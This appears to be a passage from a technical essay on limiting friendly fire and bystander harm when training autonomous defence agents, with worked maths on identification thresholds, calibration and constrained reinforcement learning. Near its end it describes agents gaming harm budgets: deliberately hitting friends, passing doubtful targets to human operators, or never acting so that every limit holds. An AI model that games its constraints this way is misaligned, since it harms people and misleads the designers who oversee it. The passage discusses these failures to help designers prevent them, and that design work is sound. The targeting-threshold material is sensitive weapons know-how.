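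*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) reports live-fire exercises in which twelve military police officers used rifles fitted with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. They also wore goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees. Both the dimming and the aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets the officers shot, but neither significantly affected how many threats they missed. Judging the aid only by the number of enemies stopped would therefore not have revealed the effect of its reliability on friendly fire.

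In the most recent of these experiments, the adviser was sometimes an AI system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 civilians of similar age and education label aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The participants then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The cadets changed it 8.5% of the time when they were told the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6% when they were told testing was still going on. For civilians the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, so this information had almost no effect on them. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made little difference to either group.

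Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgment, but the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians. With only two possible answers, the civilians were close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from anyone. The groups also took part three years apart. The cadets' response to the description of testing is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

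Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more errors from over-relying on an aid that is always highly accurate than on one whose accuracy varies. An aid that is nearly always right gives its users little practice in noticing when it is wrong.

### What carries over to a learned agent

Most of the numbers from these experiments do not carry over to learned agents. An agent has no trigger finger that can act out of habit, and it does not get frightened or tired. A pause of 450 milliseconds would help it only if new information arrived during the pause or its training had taught it to use the time. The one close parallel is in how the habit forms.

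Wilson and colleagues explain their results with a computer model by Peebles and Bothell, in which the strategy of responding to anything that appears competes with the strategy of checking what it is first. A quick correct response strengthens responding at once, while a wrong response strengthens checking. When nearly everything is a proper target, checking is seldom strengthened. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way.

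The site-defence example shows when an agent would learn to launch without checking. Suppose it gains one point for each intruder it nets and loses one for each friendly or neutral drone. Checking is perfectly accurate but takes time, so a tenth of the intruders get past. If 60 of 100 contacts are intruders, launching at everything scores 60 − 40 = 20 points and checking scores 54. If 95 are intruders, launching at everything scores 90 and checking scores 85.5. Launching at everything scores higher once intruders exceed about 91% of contacts. An agent trained on scenes with a higher share of intruders than that learns to launch by default, even though its reward penalises mistakes and its sensors could have identified the contacts correctly.

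With a penalty of 19 points per mistake, checking would be the better policy if 95 of every 100 contacts were intruders, but not if more than 99.5 were. Whether an agent learns to check therefore depends on both the penalty and the mixture of contacts in training. A designer can test whether an agent nets friendly drones because it can't identify them by giving it the true identity of every contact in the simulator. If it stops netting them, identification was the problem, but if it continues, better sensors won't help.

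Separating identification from the decision to act is safer still. A classifier estimates the probability that a contact is an intruder, and an explicit rule sets how high that probability must be before the agent launches. Designers can then inspect and correct each part, which is much harder when a single network turns sensor readings directly into launches.

### The decision threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the contact is an opponent. Stopping an opponent brings a benefit $B$, and hitting anyone else has a cost $C$. Compared with holding back, acting has an expected value of

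$$pB - (1-p)C$$

This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a mistake is 19 times as bad as letting an intruder through, then $C = 19B$ and the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. With $C = 9B$ it would be 0.90, and with $C = 99B$ it would be 0.99. Requiring an agent to be 95% sure is therefore a value judgment, and whoever sets the figure should be able to explain why losing one friendly drone is as bad as letting 19 intruders through, rather than 9 or 99.

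An agent that launched at 100 contacts, each exactly 95% likely to be an intruder, would still hit about five that were not intruders. The rule allows those losses because the 95 successes balance them. It also leaves out harm to people below, which even a correct launch can cause. To include it, a designer can subtract the expected harm, $D$, from the value of every launch, which raises the threshold to $(C+D)/(B+C)$. With $C = 19B$ and $D = 0.5B$, the agent must be 97.5% sure. With $D = B$, it should never launch, because the harm cancels the benefit even when the target is certainly an intruder.

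The same rule also tells an agent how strong its evidence must be. Evidence justifies a launch only if it is at least

$$\frac{P(\text{not an opponent})}{P(\text{opponent})}\times\frac{C}{B}$$

times as likely to come from an opponent as from anyone else, where the probabilities are those before the evidence arrives. These starting probabilities are the base rates. In the normal case of the site-defence example, with 60% intruders, the evidence must be about 13 times as likely to come from an intruder. If only 10% of contacts are intruders, it must be 171 times as likely.

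This reasoning is only a partial defense of the participants in the doorway experiment. A person surrounded by enemies is right to demand less evidence before shooting when a figure is hard to make out, but the caps were clearly visible, and no base rate justifies shooting somebody who is plainly a friend.

### A contact that does not answer

Suppose that a site-defence agent sends an identification query to a contact and gets no reply. Friendly drones answer 95% of such queries, and intruders and neutral drones never do. Of 100 contacts in the normal case, 60 silent ones are intruders, 10 are neutral and 1.5 are friendly. The probability that a silent contact is friendly is therefore

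$$\frac{0.30\times 0.05}{0.30\times 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.10} = \frac{1.5}{71.5} \approx 2\%$$

A designer who concludes from this that no reply means hostile could be misled when a fault reduces replies to 60%. The table shows that case, and the case where the fault coincides with a busy hour in which 80% of contacts are returning friends, 10% are intruders and 10% are neutral. The last column shows how many times likelier further evidence must be if the contact is an intruder than if it is not, to raise the probability of "intruder" to 95%.

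| Situation | Silent contact is an intruder | Friendly | Neutral | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends answer 95% of queries | 84% | 2% | 14% | 3.6 times |
| Friends answer 60% | 73% | 15% | 12% | 7 times |
| Friends answer 60%, and most contacts are returning friends | 19% | 62% | 19% | 80 times |

Every row uses the same rule, "no reply means hostile", but in the last row it is wrong four times out of five. An agent could adjust for this only if it knew both how many friends were in the air and the state of its equipment.

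Even in the first row, silence does not justify a launch. The probability that a silent contact is an intruder is 84%, short of the required 95%, because neutral drones do not answer either. An analysis that considered only friendly fire would miss this. If the agents netted every silent contact, they would stop all 60 intruders but also hit 11.5 other drones. At $C = 19B$, the loss would be 3.6 times the benefit.

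The average reply rate of 60% could also have different causes. Each friendly drone may have an unreliable transmitter, or the transmitters may be fine and the agent's own receiver may be dead 37% of the time, which makes every friend silent at once. When the receiver is dead, silence carries no information, so a silent contact in the busy hour is a friend with probability 80%.

The agent can distinguish the two by querying a drone that it knows to be friendly, such as one on its launch pad. If the drone doesn't answer, the probability that the receiver is dead rises from 37% to 92%. If it does answer, the receiver works, and silence from an unknown contact is again evidence that the contact is an intruder. Even then, a silent contact in the busy hour would have only a 42% probability of being an intruder.

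### Cues that share a cause, and old reports

An agent that cannot launch on silence alone can look for other evidence. Suppose a camera labels 90% of intruders as "intruder", but also 10% of friendly and neutral drones. An intruder is then nine times as likely as another drone to get the label, which is more than the 3.6 times needed in normal conditions. If the agents net only silent contacts with that label, they stop 54 of the 60 intruders and hit about one other drone. In the busy hour with faulty replies, the same rule would stop 9 of 10 intruders but hit about four other drones, three of them friendly, so a silent contact with that label is only 68% likely to be an intruder.

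The agent might take a second picture. If the two pictures were independent, two "intruder" labels would count for 9 × 9 = 81, and the probability would rise to just over 95%, enough for the agent to launch. But two pictures from the same camera, in the same light and from the same angle, are likely to repeat the same mistake. If the second picture always repeats the label of the first, the probability stays at 68%. If it does so half the time and is otherwise independent, the probability is 79%. In either case, an agent that treated the pictures as independent would launch at a contact that had at least a one-in-five chance of being someone other than an intruder.

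Cues from different sensors can also share a cause. A friendly drone with a failing battery may stop answering queries, take a shortcut home and fly unusually low. A simple model would count these as three independent signs of an intruder, although the battery caused all three. Designers can look for such links by simulating faults that affect several cues together, and by measuring how often the cues are wrong at the same time. If they have too few examples to measure this, the cautious choice is to count related cues as one.

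Evidence also gets weaker with age. A friendly drone that flies at up to 20 metres per second could be 100 metres from its last reported position after 5 seconds and 600 metres away after 30, so the area in which it might be has grown 36-fold. The agent should treat any contact in that larger area as possibly friendly. Many displays instead remove a track when its reports stop arriving, so a friend whose data link fails disappears from the picture when it most needs protection.

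A report that no friendly drones are in the air has to expire too. If there is a 2% chance each minute that one takes off without the agent hearing of it, the report has a 45% chance of being out of date after half an hour. An identification stays reliable for longer if the agent has tracked the contact continuously since the contact answered a query. If the track breaks, or two drones pass so close that the sensors might swap them, the agent has to repeat the identification.

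### Calibration

All of this depends on $p$ being calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 95% of the contacts to which it gives a 95% probability of being intruders are intruders. A classifier that usually picks the right label can still be poorly calibrated if it assigns far too high a probability to its wrong labels.

Suppose the classifier gives some contacts a 97% probability of being intruders, but only 85% of them are. The agent calculates an expected gain of 0.4$B$ per launch, but each launch loses 2$B$ on average. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks tended to be overconfident in this way and that temperature scaling could largely correct it. This method divides the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. The designer chooses the number that makes the probabilities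 best fit a separate set of labelled examples.

Such a correction holds only while new contacts resemble those examples. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on increasingly distorted or unfamiliar data. Every method's calibration worsened as the data changed, and good calibration on familiar data was a poor predictor of calibration on the rest. Combining several separately trained networks performed best overall. A designer who calibrates an identification system in clear weather, with every transmitter working, should therefore not assume that identifications made with 95% confidence will be right 95% of the time in bad weather or when transmitters fail.

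One kind of change is easy to correct for. If the mixture of contacts changes but each type of drone still looks the same to the sensors, the designer can multiply each probability by the ratio of the new base rate to the old one, then rescale so that they add up to 100%:

$$p'(k) = \frac{p(k)\,\pi'(k)/\pi(k)}{\sum_j p(j)\,\pi'(j)/\pi(j)}$$

Here $p(k)$ is the classifier's probability for type $k$, and $\pi(k)$ and $\pi'(k)$ are the old and new shares of that type. A classifier trained on the normal mixture might give a contact a 97% probability of being an intruder, 2% of being friendly and 1% of being neutral. In the busy hour the corrected probabilities are 72%, 24% and 4%, so the agent should hold back. The new shares can come from a simple count, such as the number of friendly drones that have left and not returned.

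The correction does not work when the evidence changes, as when a receiver breaks or fog blurs the camera. The designer then needs many examples collected under those conditions. A calibrated classifier should be wrong about five of every 100 contacts it rates at 95%, but chance alone will often produce anywhere from two to eight errors. A hundred examples therefore cannot reliably distinguish a classifier that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 92%, although at $C = 19B$ that difference determines whether a launch is worth making.

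### "Unknown", waiting and looking again

A classifier that has learned only the labels "intruder", "friendly" and "neutral" must split all of its probability among them, even for a weather balloon, so it needs an explicit "unknown" output. This output should cover contacts with conflicting evidence and contacts unlike anything in the training data, which may otherwise get a confident label. Strong disagreement among separately trained networks is one sign that a contact is unfamiliar. Deliberate imitation by an opponent is harder to detect because the contact may look entirely familiar.

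The "unknown" label must also lead to a specific action, or it protects nobody, as on the Gettysburg. A site-defence agent that labels something "unknown" should keep watching, move for a better view, query again or ask a teammate.

An agent will learn to use such an option only if guessing earns it less reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument about chatbots in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores highest. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a level $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. At $t = 0.95$ the deduction is 19 points, which equals the ratio of loss to benefit in the site-defence example.

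However, a soldier who waits until he is close enough to be sure of a target has lost his advantage, according to an American cavalry officer who worked on combat identification. He said in DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999) that weapons can kill at a greater range than soldiers can identify a target.

The cost of waiting can go into the calculation. Suppose that the agent can take one picture with the camera described above, and that 10% of intruders get away while it does so. If it launches only when the label is "intruder", the expected value of looking first is

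$$0.9\times 0.9\,pB - 0.1\,(1-p)C$$

With $C = 19B$, this gives three ranges. Below a probability of 0.70, one picture cannot justify a launch, so the agent should hold back unless it can get better evidence. Between 0.70 and 0.99, it should take a picture first. It should launch at once only above 0.99. The threshold of 0.95 was correct for a choice between acting now and never acting. When the agent can look again, it should require more certainty to launch without doing so. In the normal case, a silent contact has a probability of 0.84, so the agent should take the picture.

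Delay changes these ranges little, because a mistake is so much worse than a missed intruder. If 30% of intruders got away during the look, the middle range would still run from 0.75 to 0.98. Looking first remains the best choice for some contacts until almost 89% of intruders would escape. With a smaller $C$ or a worse camera, that threshold would be much lower.

Waiting also does more harm at some times than at others. An intruder 2,000 metres from the site, flying at 20 metres per second, will take 100 seconds to arrive. If a launch needs 10 seconds, the agent can keep looking for 90 seconds without losing its chance to stop the intruder, provided that it has a net ready and no other intruder to deal with. It can spend that time on queries and pictures from new angles, which are less likely to repeat an earlier mistake. Because discounting encourages the agent to act early, the designer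 has to give it the actual deadline and penalize it for intruders that get through, rather than for every second it spends finding out who is there.

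## Write the constraint: what counts as harm and how much is allowed

The decision threshold controls the risk of each launch but not the total risk, so agents that launch twice as often at equally doubtful contacts will make about twice as many mistakes. To limit the total, designers write a constraint. It consists of a cost, which is a number assigned to each harm and kept separate from the reward, and a budget, which is the total cost allowed. Before setting either, designers have to decide what the program should count as harm.

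### Whose harm, which events and who pays

A program counts harm only to the victims its designer lists. In the site-defence example, the designer could easily list the drones and forget the people below them. Harm to teammates and harm to bystanders also need to be counted and limited separately. Under a single shared limit, the agents would use most of the allowed harm on neutral drones, because a surviving teammate can help them stop intruders and a neutral drone cannot.

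The designer must next choose which events count toward the harm limit. Actual damage matters most, but it may be too rare to learn from. If a team hits one friendly drone in 100 episodes, the training algorithm gets only one example from all those episodes. Near misses are more common, so counting them would provide more examples. The designer could also count the risk at the moment of launch, so that two equally reckless launches count the same even if one misses.

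A graded cost combines hits and near misses in one number. Suppose nets should stay at least 10 metres away from friendly drones, and the cost of a launch is the number of metres by which the net comes inside that distance. A net that passes at 9 metres has a cost of 1, and a direct hit has a cost of 10. Ten passes at 9 metres then have the same total cost as one destroyed drone, which few designers would intend. Separate budgets for hits and near misses are safer.

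Opponents cause harm too. An intruder might ram a neutral drone while the agents are still checking the intruder's identity. If the constraint ignores such harm, agents can satisfy it perfectly by never launching. If the constraint counts such harm toward the same budget as the agents' own hits, they may net one neutral drone to save two others. Some people would accept that trade, but a designer should choose it openly, so harm the agents cause should be counted separately from harm they fail to prevent. To find out whether the agents could have prevented a collision, the designer can rerun the episode with an earlier launch.

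Finally, two agents can cause a harm together. Suppose one agent wrongly reports a friendly drone as an intruder, and another trusts the report and nets it. Penalising only the second agent gives the first no reason to report more carefully, but penalising all four agents equally punishes two that had no part in the harm. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) illustrates the problem with equal blame. Three robots are pushing a load towards an obstacle, and one of them should push sideways while the others keep going. Penalising all three equally gives them conflicting corrections, and they get stuck.

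Their remedy is to divide the charge by influence. They use a simulator that can calculate how much the safety margin would change if one agent had acted slightly differently. If $z_{i,t}$ is the size of that change for agent $i$ at time $t$, the agent's share of the charge is

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}$$

With one obstacle, teams trained this way delivered the load without touching the obstacle in 36% of episodes, compared with 7% for the better of two earlier constrained methods. The methods also calculated the cost differently, so the sharing rule may not explain all of the improvement. With three obstacles, the new method's success rate was only 3.5%.

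The rule measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so it can assign as much of the harm to a robot that swerves to save the load as to the one that endangered it. It also works better for small changes in movement than for false reports. For reports, a designer can rerun the episode with the report corrected and check whether the hit still happens. If the hit needed both the false report and the launch, each agent is assigned the full harm. The assigned amounts then add up to more than the actual harm, so the team's budget should still count the hit once. Zheng and colleagues likewise divide the total among agents only to train them, and compare the original total with the budget.

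### The constrained Markov game

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with costs and budgets added. For the site-defence team, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_T(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d_T \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_B(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d_B$$

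Here $s_t$ is the true state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the set of actions that all the agents take, and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The cost $c_T$ is 1 whenever the team hits a teammate, $c_B$ is 1 whenever it hits a bystander, and $d_T$ and $d_B$ are the two budgets. Each agent still chooses its action from its own observation $o_{i,t}$, so the team's policy is a product of individual ones:

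$$\pi(a_t\mid o_t)=\prod_i \pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})$$

Zheng and colleagues use a version with one shared cost and no opponents. In a contest, the averages also depend on how the opponents behave, so a team that stays within its budget against its training opponents may exceed it against others.

The formula discounts rewards but not costs. If it discounted costs at 0.99 too, almost three hits 100 steps into the episode would count the same as one hit at the start.

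A designer could instead subtract the costs from the reward as penalties. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that treating safety as one more objective gives no guarantee, because the result depends on the weight it gets. A penalty fixes that weight but lets the amount of harm vary. With a budget, the designer sets how much harm is allowed and the training algorithm finds the weight.

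The size of the budget is a value judgment, like the decision threshold, and it should be stated in a unit that people can picture. Suppose the teammate budget is 0.01 hits per episode. That allows one hit for every 3,000 friendly drones the agents meet in the normal case, with 30 friendly drones per episode, and one for every 8,000 in the busy hour, with 80. A budget per episode caps the total harm, but the risk it allows for each friendly drone depends on how many are flying. A budget per encounter gives each one the same protection regardless of traffic.

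### Three kinds of limit

The budgets above limit the average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of limit, of which three cover most of the practical choices. If $N$ is the number of wrongful hits in an episode, a designer can limit

- the expected cost: $\mathbb{E}[N]\le d$
- the probability of any harm: $P(N\ge 1)\le\delta$
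- the cost in every single state: $P\big(c(s_t,a_t)=0\big)=1$ for every step $t$

One team might make one wrongful hit in 1 of every 100 episodes. Another might make ten in 1 of every 1,000, perhaps because a failed receiver occasionally makes every friendly drone look silent at once. Both teams average 0.01 wrongful hits per episode.

| Limit | One hit in 1 of 100 episodes | Ten hits in 1 of 1,000 episodes |
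|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 hits per episode on average | 0.01: allowed | 0.01: allowed |
| At most a 0.5% chance of any hit | 1%: forbidden | 0.1%: allowed |
| No hit in any state | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| At most one hit on average in the worst 0.1% of episodes | 1: allowed | 10: forbidden |

The limit on probability favours the second team, although a designer who fears a disaster would prefer the first. The last row shows a fourth kind of limit, on the average over the worst cases, which statisticians call conditional value at risk. It catches disasters only if the designer averages over a small enough share of the worst cases. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, judge network defenders on the worst 5%, but both teams here would average 0.2 hits over their worst 5% of episodes.

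The first two limits are related, because the probability of at least one hit cannot exceed the expected number of hits. A budget of 0.01 hits per episode therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of any hit. The same number applied to each step would be much weaker, because an average of 1% harmful steps would allow one in every 100-step episode. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) states more generally that keeping the average step safe is necessary but not sufficient for keeping a whole episode safe.

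*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) puts a limit on the probability that anything goes wrong into the same mathematical form as a limit on expected cost. In effect, an episode costs 1 if anything goes wrong in it and 0 otherwise. This suits a small drone that must not crash, one of the robots trained in the paper. In the site-defence example, however, wrongful hits after the first add no cost, so the constraint does not discourage them. The cost in Zheng and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, since it rises only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the episode. A designer can avoid this by also limiting the expected number of wrongful hits.

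With imperfect sensors, an agent can guarantee that it never hits a friend only by never launching. A limit on every state is therefore more useful for rules that the agent can check from its own observations, such as "never launch at a contact that has answered a friendly query and stayed in view since". A sensible constraint might combine an absolute ban on hits that the agent can recognise as wrong, an allowance for mistakes it could not have recognised, and a limit on harm in the worst episodes.

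### True identities and the agent's beliefs

In training, the simulator has every drone's true identity, so it can penalize every wrongful hit, even one where the agent's evidence pointed to an intruder. This gives the agent a reason to check identities. If the simulator penalized only hits on drones that the agent's evidence showed to be friendly, the agent could avoid all penalties by never sending a query.

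Once in service, the agents have no access to the true identities of their targets, so they can only estimate from their beliefs how much of their budget they have used. Each launch adds the probability that the target is friendly to a teammate tally, and the probability that it is neutral to a bystander tally. For a silent contact in the normal case, these probabilities are about 0.02 and 0.14. If the probabilities are calibrated, the tallies will match the true number of hits on average, and the agents can stop launching on doubtful evidence when a tally nears its limit.

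The tallies are inaccurate when the agent's beliefs are wrong. For example, if a fault has cut friendly drones' reply rate to 60% and the agent doesn't know, it will underestimate the harm from netting silent teammates by a factor of about seven.

Designers can leave a margin, for example by training the agents to a budget of 0.005 when the real limit is 0.01. Mestres and colleagues calculate the margin needed to cover errors from estimating costs with a limited number of practice episodes, but their calculation assumes that those episodes resemble real ones. Halving the budget can't cover a sevenfold error, so designers have to put the faults into the simulator first and use the margin for the error that remains.

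Unknown contacts should count as bystanders by default. If the classifier gives a contact an 80% probability of being an intruder and a 20% probability of being "unknown", the agent should add 0.2 to its bystander tally. Otherwise, agents that recognise fewer contacts could hit more of them without using up their budget.

Designers can learn more by judging each decision both by what was true and by the evidence the agent had. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the same decisions to repair computers got different accuracy scores under the two standards. An agent needs better sensing if a launch was wrong but the evidence supported it. It needs a better policy if the evidence didn't support the launch, even if the target turned out to be an intruder.

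### Bystanders that nobody listed

A rescue helicopter may need to land on a field that the agents have covered with fallen drones and nets, although no designer thought of helicopters. Researchers who study side effects look for a general penalty that would protect such bystanders without naming them.

A common approach compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Leike and colleagues point out that when doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, this comparison gives the agent an incentive to avoid its task or to undo the results afterwards. In a contest, doing nothing usually does lead to a bad outcome. If the site-defence agents do nothing, the intruders reach the site, so stopping them counts as a large side effect.

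Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, ask instead how well others could pursue their own aims afterwards. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

Each $V$ describes the aims of someone who might use the environment later, and $V(s')$ is how well that person could expect to do from $s'$. $P(V)$ is the probability of those aims, and $\alpha_2$, the "caring coefficient", sets how much weight the agent gives them. The designer has to specify what people might want to do, but not who they will be.

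They tested a related reward with two agents sharing a small grid world at the same time. Both needed the only key to a factory. When the first agent gave no weight to the second, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. With a weight just above 1/90, it returned the key, which lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the other agent's by 90. With a weight above 1, it let the other go first. A tiny weight was enough to make the agent return the key because it lost so little by doing so. Sparing a bystander in a contest can mean letting an intruder get away, so it may need a much larger weight.

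One of their variants suits harm prevention better, because it takes away reward for making others worse off than they were at the start but gives none for making them better off. Rewritten as a cost for the constrained game, it becomes

$$c = \sum_V P(V)\,\max\big(0,\;V(s_0)-V(s')\big)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. Covering the field with wreckage now has a cost, and the agents can't cancel it by making life easier for a delivery company. If one $V$ stands for several people, though, gains and losses among them can still cancel out.

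All this assumes that the designer has a realistic list of possible aims, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not tried to solve the problem of obtaining one. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) takes a shortcut. The agent imagines itself in another's position and estimates the value of being there. That works only if the two share some aims, and a guard drone has little in common with a rescue helicopter. Both methods come from settings without opponents. In a contest, the designer has to leave the intruders' aims out of the sum, which again requires telling intruders from everyone else. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which tests another such penalty, advises developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty". These measures make sense as a supplement to the list of known bystanders.

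### Network defence and the CAGE challenges

Defending computer networks raises the same questions. Isolating or rebuilding an infected machine can stop an intruder from spreading, but it also cuts off legitimate users, as *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) notes. The scoring in the CAGE challenges, public contests for programs that defend a simulated network, shows how hard that harm is to quantify.

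In the second challenge, the defender lost 0.1 points per turn for each user's machine the attacker had breached, 1 for each breached server and 10 if the attacker disrupted the main operational server. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists these penalties and a flat 1-point penalty for restoring a machine from a clean copy. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) argues that the restoration penalty should instead depend on how many users lose access and what kind of users they are.

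The fourth challenge, *CAGE Challenge 4* from the defence research partnership TTCP, moved in that direction. Simulated users work on every machine, and the five defending agents lose points when those users cannot work or reach a service, whether the attacker or a defender caused the failure. For example, a defender can block all traffic to a zone, but loses points when users try to get through. Most of these users belong to the organisation that the agents defend, so they are teammates rather than bystanders.

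The penalties depend on the zone and the phase of the mission. While the first drone mission is running, defenders lose 10 points for each failed attempt to work in its operational zone, the same as for a successful attack there. In the contractor network, where the attacker always has a foothold, they lose up to 5 points for each failure before the missions start and nothing once they have begun. The rules still allow contractors to connect to headquarters during the missions, but defenders who lock them out are penalized only when someone in another zone cannot reach a service, so the scoring rules leave out the contractors' own lost work.

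Rice and colleagues found another penalty that the published tables do not list. The simulator deducts a point for every command to restore a machine, even if the command has no effect because the agent is still busy. When a restoration goes ahead, the defenders also lose points for the users who cannot work in the meantime, so they are penalized twice for the same downtime. The unlisted penalty made up 41% of the points lost by KEEP, one of two standard defenders, and about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and the other. The gap therefore mostly reflects how often each defender restored machines rather than how well it protected the network.

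CAGE 4 also adds everything into one score and sets no separate limit on harm to users. A defender can therefore offset cutting off more users by stopping more attacks, and the total doesn't show this tradeoff.

However, adding penalties does not always improve an agent's behavior. Bates and colleagues compared detailed rewards that included many separate penalties with simple ones, such as a point for each step in which no machine is compromised. The simple rewards often produced better defenders, which also used disruptive actions sparingly even though the rewards did not explicitly penalize them. But the researchers measured success only by counting compromised machines, so they could not show whether ordinary users were better off. As with scarce nets and neutral drones, an agent that avoids needless restorations because they waste a turn protects users only as a side effect.

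### How a written constraint goes wrong

Agents that never act satisfy every limit on the harm they cause. A budget stricter than the sensors allow can lead to this even when nobody intends it. In the normal case, agents that net only silent contacts the camera labels "intruder" make about 1.15 wrongful hits per episode. To get down to 0.01, they would have to ignore more than 99% of those contacts, and would stop about one intruder every two episodes. A second picture with independent errors would raise that to about four per episode. Before training, designers should therefore work out how many intruders the agents would miss under a given budget, and then improve the sensors or openly defend a looser budget.

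Counting preventable harm also discourages inaction. In CAGE 4, a defender that does nothing scores −6,593, compared with about −191 for KEEP, because the attacker's damage counts against it. But if preventable harm also has a strict budget, there may be no policy that meets all the limits. Li and colleagues assume the designer already knows at least one policy that meets every limit with room to spare, such as a cautious hand-written controller. Trying to find one is a useful test of the constraint. If nobody can, the designer has to change the limits or the equipment.

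Agents can also push harm onto someone else. If each agent has its own harm budget, an agent that has nearly used its budget may leave doubtful contacts to a partner, or pass them to a human operator with two seconds to decide. If the operator then makes a wrongful hit, it doesn't count against the agent. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give a milder example, in which an agent cares a great deal about a neighbour whose garden others walk through. The agent builds a fence that protects the garden but forces a third agent to take a longer route. A single budget for the whole team, including its human members, removes the benefit of passing doubtful contacts along. The budget should also cover harm outside the site, or the agents may learn to net drones where the wreckage lands on a neighbour's land.

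Agents can learn to use a harm budget deliberately. If hitting a friendly drone sometimes lets them stop two more intruders, the best policy under a budget of 0.01 may be to hit one on purpose in one episode out of 100. The budget was meant for mistakes, so hits that the agent can recognise as wrong need a separate, absolute ban.

Even that ban can leave a gap in the rules. If the malfunctioning friendly drone flies straight at the site and people are in its path, the agents break one limit by netting it and another by holding back. The designer should therefore rank the limits, for instance by putting people's safety before any drone's.

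Finally, the constraint in the code may differ from the one on paper. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that in the second CAGE challenge, only some types of attack reliably triggered the penalty they were supposed to. A simple check is to stage one episode for each harm on the list, such as a net hitting a neutral drone or wreckage falling on a person, and confirm that the simulator adds the right amount to the right harm total.

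## Train the agents with penalties or with constrained learning

A written constraint protects people only if the agents are trained to respect it. Designers can train them with fixed penalties or with constrained reinforcement learning, which searches for a penalty that keeps average harm within the set limit. The experiments closest to friendly fire have used fixed penalties.

### A fixed penalty in simulated air combat

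Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues trained teams of simulated fighter aircraft for *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An agent earned 1 to 2 points for shooting down an opponent, depending on its angle of attack and its ammunition. It lost 2 points for shooting down a friend, 2 if an opponent shot it down, and 5 for flying out of the area. The victim of friendly fire lost nothing, so the researchers tried another version in which the victim lost 2 points too.

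They tested each reward over 1,000 two-against-two battles. With the victim's penalty, friendly fire fell slightly, but so did every other event they counted, including opponents shot down. Noticeably more battles ended in a draw, with survivors on both sides. The researchers concluded that accepting the risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance, and they kept the original reward. That makes sense if the aim is to win battles, but a designer who would let 19 opponents through to save one teammate might well prefer the draws.

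Some arithmetic shows how much risk the original reward accepts. One type of aircraft has a cannon with a 70% chance of a hit. If a hit is worth 1.5 points and $q$ is the chance that the shot kills a friend, the immediate expected reward for firing is

$$0.7\times 1.5 - 2q = 1.05 - 2q$$

This stays positive until $q$ passes about 52%. For the other type, whose cannon hits 85% of the time, the limit is 64%. An agent may learn more restraint than this, because a living friend can help it later, but the penalty alone does not deter a shot with an even chance of killing a friend. To match the ratio of 19 to 1 in the site-defence example, the penalty would have to be 28.5 points, and the limit would drop below 4%. The victim's penalty does not change the shooter's calculation, because the victim receives it. It gives each aircraft a reason to stay out of its teammate's line of fire, which may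 be why the aircraft fought less.

The experiment covered only a narrow form of the problem. Every agent knew which aircraft were teammates and which were opponents, so none could mistake one for the other. The friendly fire happened because the cannon can destroy any aircraft inside a cone in front of it, including teammates near the intended target.

Each agent also observed only its nearest teammate. With two aircraft on a side, that was its only teammate, but in the battles of five against five, three teammates went unobserved. A separate policy, the commander, told each agent which opponent to attack or when to escape. The commander's reward counted opponents shot down and its own losses but left out the friendly-fire penalty. Training therefore did little to discourage the commander from ordering an attack across a teammate's path, and the agents that carried out its orders had already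 finished learning.

A much larger penalty may teach an agent to stop shooting before it has learned to aim. An untrained agent shoots almost at random. If 5% of its shots hit an opponent and 5% hit a friend, a penalty of 28.5 points per friend hit leaves it with an average loss of 1.35 points per shot.

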